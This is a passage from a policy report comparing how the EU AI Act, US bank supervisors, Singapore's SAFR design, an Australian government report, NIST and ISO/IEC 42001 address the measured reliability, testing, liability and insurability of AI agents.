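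### The EU's duties to test and to declare accuracy

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission (2025) gives border control, law enforcement and autonomous vehicles as examples. Chatbots must tell people that they are not talking to a human, and most other systems have no requirements. When the Commission was preparing the Act, an estimated 85% of AI systems were expected to be in that last group.

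The airline's agent would probably only have to disclose that it is an AI. It could mishandle one in five disrupted group bookings without breaking the Act, although customers could still bring claims under other laws.

Whether an AI system counts as high-risk depends on the purpose it serves. In May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation in the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft covers agents that coordinate linked actions if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. If the final version keeps this, a company could not escape the rules by dividing a high-risk decision among several agents.

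Two articles of the Act are directly relevant to an agent's failure rate. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the amended text on risk management, requires the provider (the company that puts a system on the market) to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The provider must reduce these risks as far as is technically feasible, judge the remaining risk acceptable, and test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

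That last phrase comes close to requiring a bound on performance, but Article 9 sets no number. The provider chooses a threshold that suits the system's purpose, and a stricter threshold takes far more tests to support. The article also excludes purely financial risks, such as an agent wasting its owner's money.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout its life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise when it interacts with people or other systems, for example through a backup or fail-safe plan. If it keeps learning in use, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later decisions.

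Providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A single overall figure could mislead a buyer whose mix of requests differs from the one tested, so a useful declaration would give a separate figure for each kind of request.

Article 15 doesn't explain how to measure any of this; it only requires the Commission to "encourage" benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to connect the article's legal terms with those machine-learning researchers use, because people who write standards need to know which measurements would satisfy the law.

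Hsu and colleagues object that the Act leaves the reliability of a deployed agent unmeasured. This is a little harsh, since providers will have to test their systems and declare the results. But providers test their systems for the setting they expect customers to use them in, not for each buyer's deployment.

None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

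Missing standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The law presumes that a provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard has met the corresponding duty. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management at AI providers. A provider therefore can't yet use a harmonised standard to show that its agent is accurate enough.

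### What US bank supervisors ask

In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their 15-year-old guidance on model risk, which is the risk of loss from faulty or misused quantitative models such as credit scores. The new text, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), describes much of what a company would need to do to bound an agent's performance. A bank should generally validate a model before using it, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. The same principles apply to models bought from a vendor.

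A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies leave banks to choose suitable controls for these systems through their ordinary risk management. The definition of a model also excludes simple rule-based software, so the guidance would cover neither a bank's agent nor the cap that limits the agent's payments.

SR 26-2 isn't binding, even for the models it covers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, confirms in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They also plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents.

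Despite the exclusion, the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026).

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework, in the notice *Super Intelligence* (2026), aimed mainly at the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, so the framework also covers ordinary customer-service agents.

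In its framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that banks classify an agent by what would happen if it failed, how much it decides for itself and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be a greater risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what a bank might do for each use of an agent. Before deployment, and again after any material change, the bank may record the agent's purpose, the data and systems it can reach, the actions it can take, and when a person has to review or suspend it. The bank may monitor both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. For riskier uses, the bank may also test whether it can detect a failure, stop the agent and carry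 on without it.

Of the public rules discussed here, this framework comes closest to an examination of a single deployment. But the law firm stresses that it creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks, and nearly every suggestion in it contains "may" or "could". A bank that never measured its agent's failure rate would not violate the framework, though its examiner might question the omission.

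State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. In September, the agencies' umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for inspecting AI, which examiners can choose whether to use.

### Checks on single actions and risks between companies

In July 2026 Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, and several industry partners published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a reference design for checking an agent's actions as it operates. As Hsu and colleagues describe it, software checks the agent's identity, its delegated authority, the institution's controls and the relevant risk thresholds before allowing an action. It then records the decision in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

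Like any runtime check, this design generally keeps working after a model update but can still let through a refund the customer is not owed. Hsu and colleagues add that outsiders can't inspect the limits unless the company also states them somewhere.

Rules for a single company may not be enough once its agents deal with other companies' agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations:

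- One organisation governs all the agents. The airline's ten customer-service agents would be an example.
- Several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules, as the airline and a group of travel agencies might.
- Agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. A customer's personal agent might ask the airline's agent for a refund.

The airline can change or stop every agent in the first situation, but only its own in the third. If thousands of customers' agents learned that mentioning a funeral gets a refund, the airline could tighten its checks, but it could not correct the agents making the claims. Reid and colleagues conclude that with each successive situation, a company can control less by itself and control depends more on shared frameworks and public infrastructure, such as standards for identifying agents.

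The report identifies who could act on each risk, but it makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the government to anything. It also warns that there are gaps in the evidence on how groups of agents fail, and that some methods of oversight rely on features of current models that may not last.

### Standards for organisations, products and identities

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which organises a company's work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. According to Hsu and colleagues, it contains no metric, threshold or benchmark and lacks the concepts of an agent's autonomy, actions and operating domain. Two companies could both follow the framework and accept very different failure rates.

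NIST also runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers agents' identity, the evaluation of their security, and their ability to work with other systems. One of NIST's centres is separately working on how to identify and authorise agents. Identity standards would help the airline confirm that a message came from a travel agency's authorised agent, but not that the agent had entered the right number of pupils.

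Among existing standards, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, comes closest to certification. Accredited outside auditors check that an organisation has a well-structured system of policies and responsibilities. Hsu and colleagues point out that the certificate doesn't cover how any particular agent behaves. If the airline had sound procedures for approving and monitoring AI, it could presumably hold a certificate while its agent failed on 20% of disrupted groups. Good procedures should eventually reveal that failure rate, but the certificate doesn't show whether they have.

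MLCommons' maturity ladder, discussed earlier, measures how an agentic product behaves on a defined task. Testers normally run such tests before release and when the version changes. The results describe behaviour under the conditions the tester chose, so the consortium is also working on a separate profile for each deployment.

Hsu and colleagues illustrate how these pieces could work together with the example of a bank that uses an agent to reconcile payments that don't match its records. The vendor's tests show that the agent does this well. The bank's risk managers ban it from moving money, and a runtime check blocks a transfer it tries to make. When the vendor ships a new model, the bank suspends its claim about the agent's reliability until it has tested the new version. No single certificate or test would have covered all of this.

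### Who is liable

Insurers usually pay for harm that somebody is legally responsible for, but legal responsibility may be hard to determine when an agent is involved. Under negligence law, an injured person generally has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Interface's policy paper *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) explains that this is difficult because several companies may have built parts of the agent and its behaviour is hard to predict. Each company can therefore argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

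Interface proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents. The user would be mostly liable at the lowest levels, and liability would shift towards developers as the agent decides more for itself. The idea comes from British law on automated vehicles, under which the person in the car is not to blame for how the car drives itself. An insurer compensates the victim promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

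The comparison with self-driving cars is limited because an airline has more control over its agent than a passenger has over the car. The airline writes the agent's policy, chooses its tools and sets its refund limit. Interface accepts that users may have duties over how they configure an agent, and these could be extensive for a company.

Testing also affects liability. If an airline's own tests show that its agent fails on one in five disrupted groups, the airline would struggle to claim that the next failure was unforeseeable. Some companies might prefer not to test, although a court could treat that as a failure to take reasonable care.

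### Why insurers need failure data

Ordinary business insurance may not cover losses caused by an AI agent. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that found significant gaps in standard policies. For example, a policy that covers theft by outsiders may not cover a payment that the company's own agent made with valid credentials.

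The same report found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, or almost elevenfold. An insurer can't set a price from this figure, because the number of AI systems in use also grew. If that number rose elevenfold, the average system was no more likely to lead to a lawsuit than before. The figure also covers all generative AI, so it doesn't isolate the risk from agents.

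To set a premium, an insurer estimates how often claims will occur and how much each will cost, then adds its expenses and a margin. Suppose it has covered 50 similar agents for a year without a serious incident, and such an incident would cost $1 million. By the rule of three, each agent's chance of an incident could still be as high as 6% a year, so the expected annual cost per agent is between almost nothing and $60,000. If the insurer charges $60,000, companies with careful controls may not buy cover, leaving it with the riskiest customers. To bring the upper figure down to $6,000, it would need about 500 agents and a year without incidents, and by then many of the agents would probably run on newer models.

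Shared models make the problem worse. If each of the 50 agents has an independent 2% chance of an incident, the insurer has about a 0.3% chance of five or more claims in a year. But if they all run on one model and fail together after a bad update, the insurer has a 2% chance of 50 claims, totaling $50 million. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second case.

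Insurers can price a limit enforced by software more easily than a failure rate. The airline's cap of $5,000 a day limits its refund losses to about $1.8 million a year, whatever its agent does. An insurer could check the cap and calculate its largest possible payout for wrong refunds without any claims history. It would still need failure data to estimate the likely payout and to price harms that no cap covers.

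### Should binding tests come now?

US state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). American Banker also reports that the April guidance leaves many concerns about agents for bankers to sort out themselves. Hsu and colleagues would like a shared framework before there is a crisis. They warn that if a serious incident forces regulators to act without one, the rules will probably be crude and will hold back useful agents too.

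American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the agencies' exclusion, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework, but insists that banks must still govern their agents. In Europe, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus postponed this problem without fixing it.

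The measures' record so far supports caution. The Princeton group could correct its faulty consistency formula and publish new scores, but a legislature might have taken years to amend a law that contained it. No one knows yet whether agents that pass the proposed certification tests cause fewer incidents.

Waiting also has a drawback, because researchers can find out which measures predict incidents only if companies record their tests and failures, and few publish either voluntarily. A law could require companies to test each deployment and report the results and any serious incidents, without fixing a formula or a pass mark. That would give researchers and insurers some of the data they lack, and the measures could still improve. Complying would take companies time and money, and some would choose easy tests, so supervisors would need to see how each company tested as well as its score.

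The EU has tried something similar, with a law that requires testing but leaves the methods to standards bodies. Its experience supports both sides. The EU passed the law before anyone had agreed how to measure compliance, and had to postpone the testing duty. But it had asked the standards bodies for those methods in 2023, so waiting longer would not necessarily have produced them.

The table compares the main regimes.

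| Regime | What it examines | Measured behaviour or process? | When the agent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | A product, for its intended purpose | Both, with thresholds that the provider chooses | Risk management continues, and performance must stay consistent |
| SR 26-2 | A bank's conventional models, but not agents | Both, but not binding | Doesn't apply to agents |
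| OCC framework | A bank's controls over each use of AI | Mainly process, with testing suggested | The bank may reassess after a material change |
| SAFR | Each action | Neither; it enforces limits | The checks still apply to every action |
| Australian report | Interactions between agents | Neither; it analyses risks and controls | Advises companies to govern continuously |
| NIST risk framework | The organisation | Process | Left to the organisation |
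| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management of AI | Process, checked by auditors | The certificate makes no claim about the agent, old or new |
| MLCommons product tests | A product, one task at a time | Measured behaviour | Testers need to run the new version |
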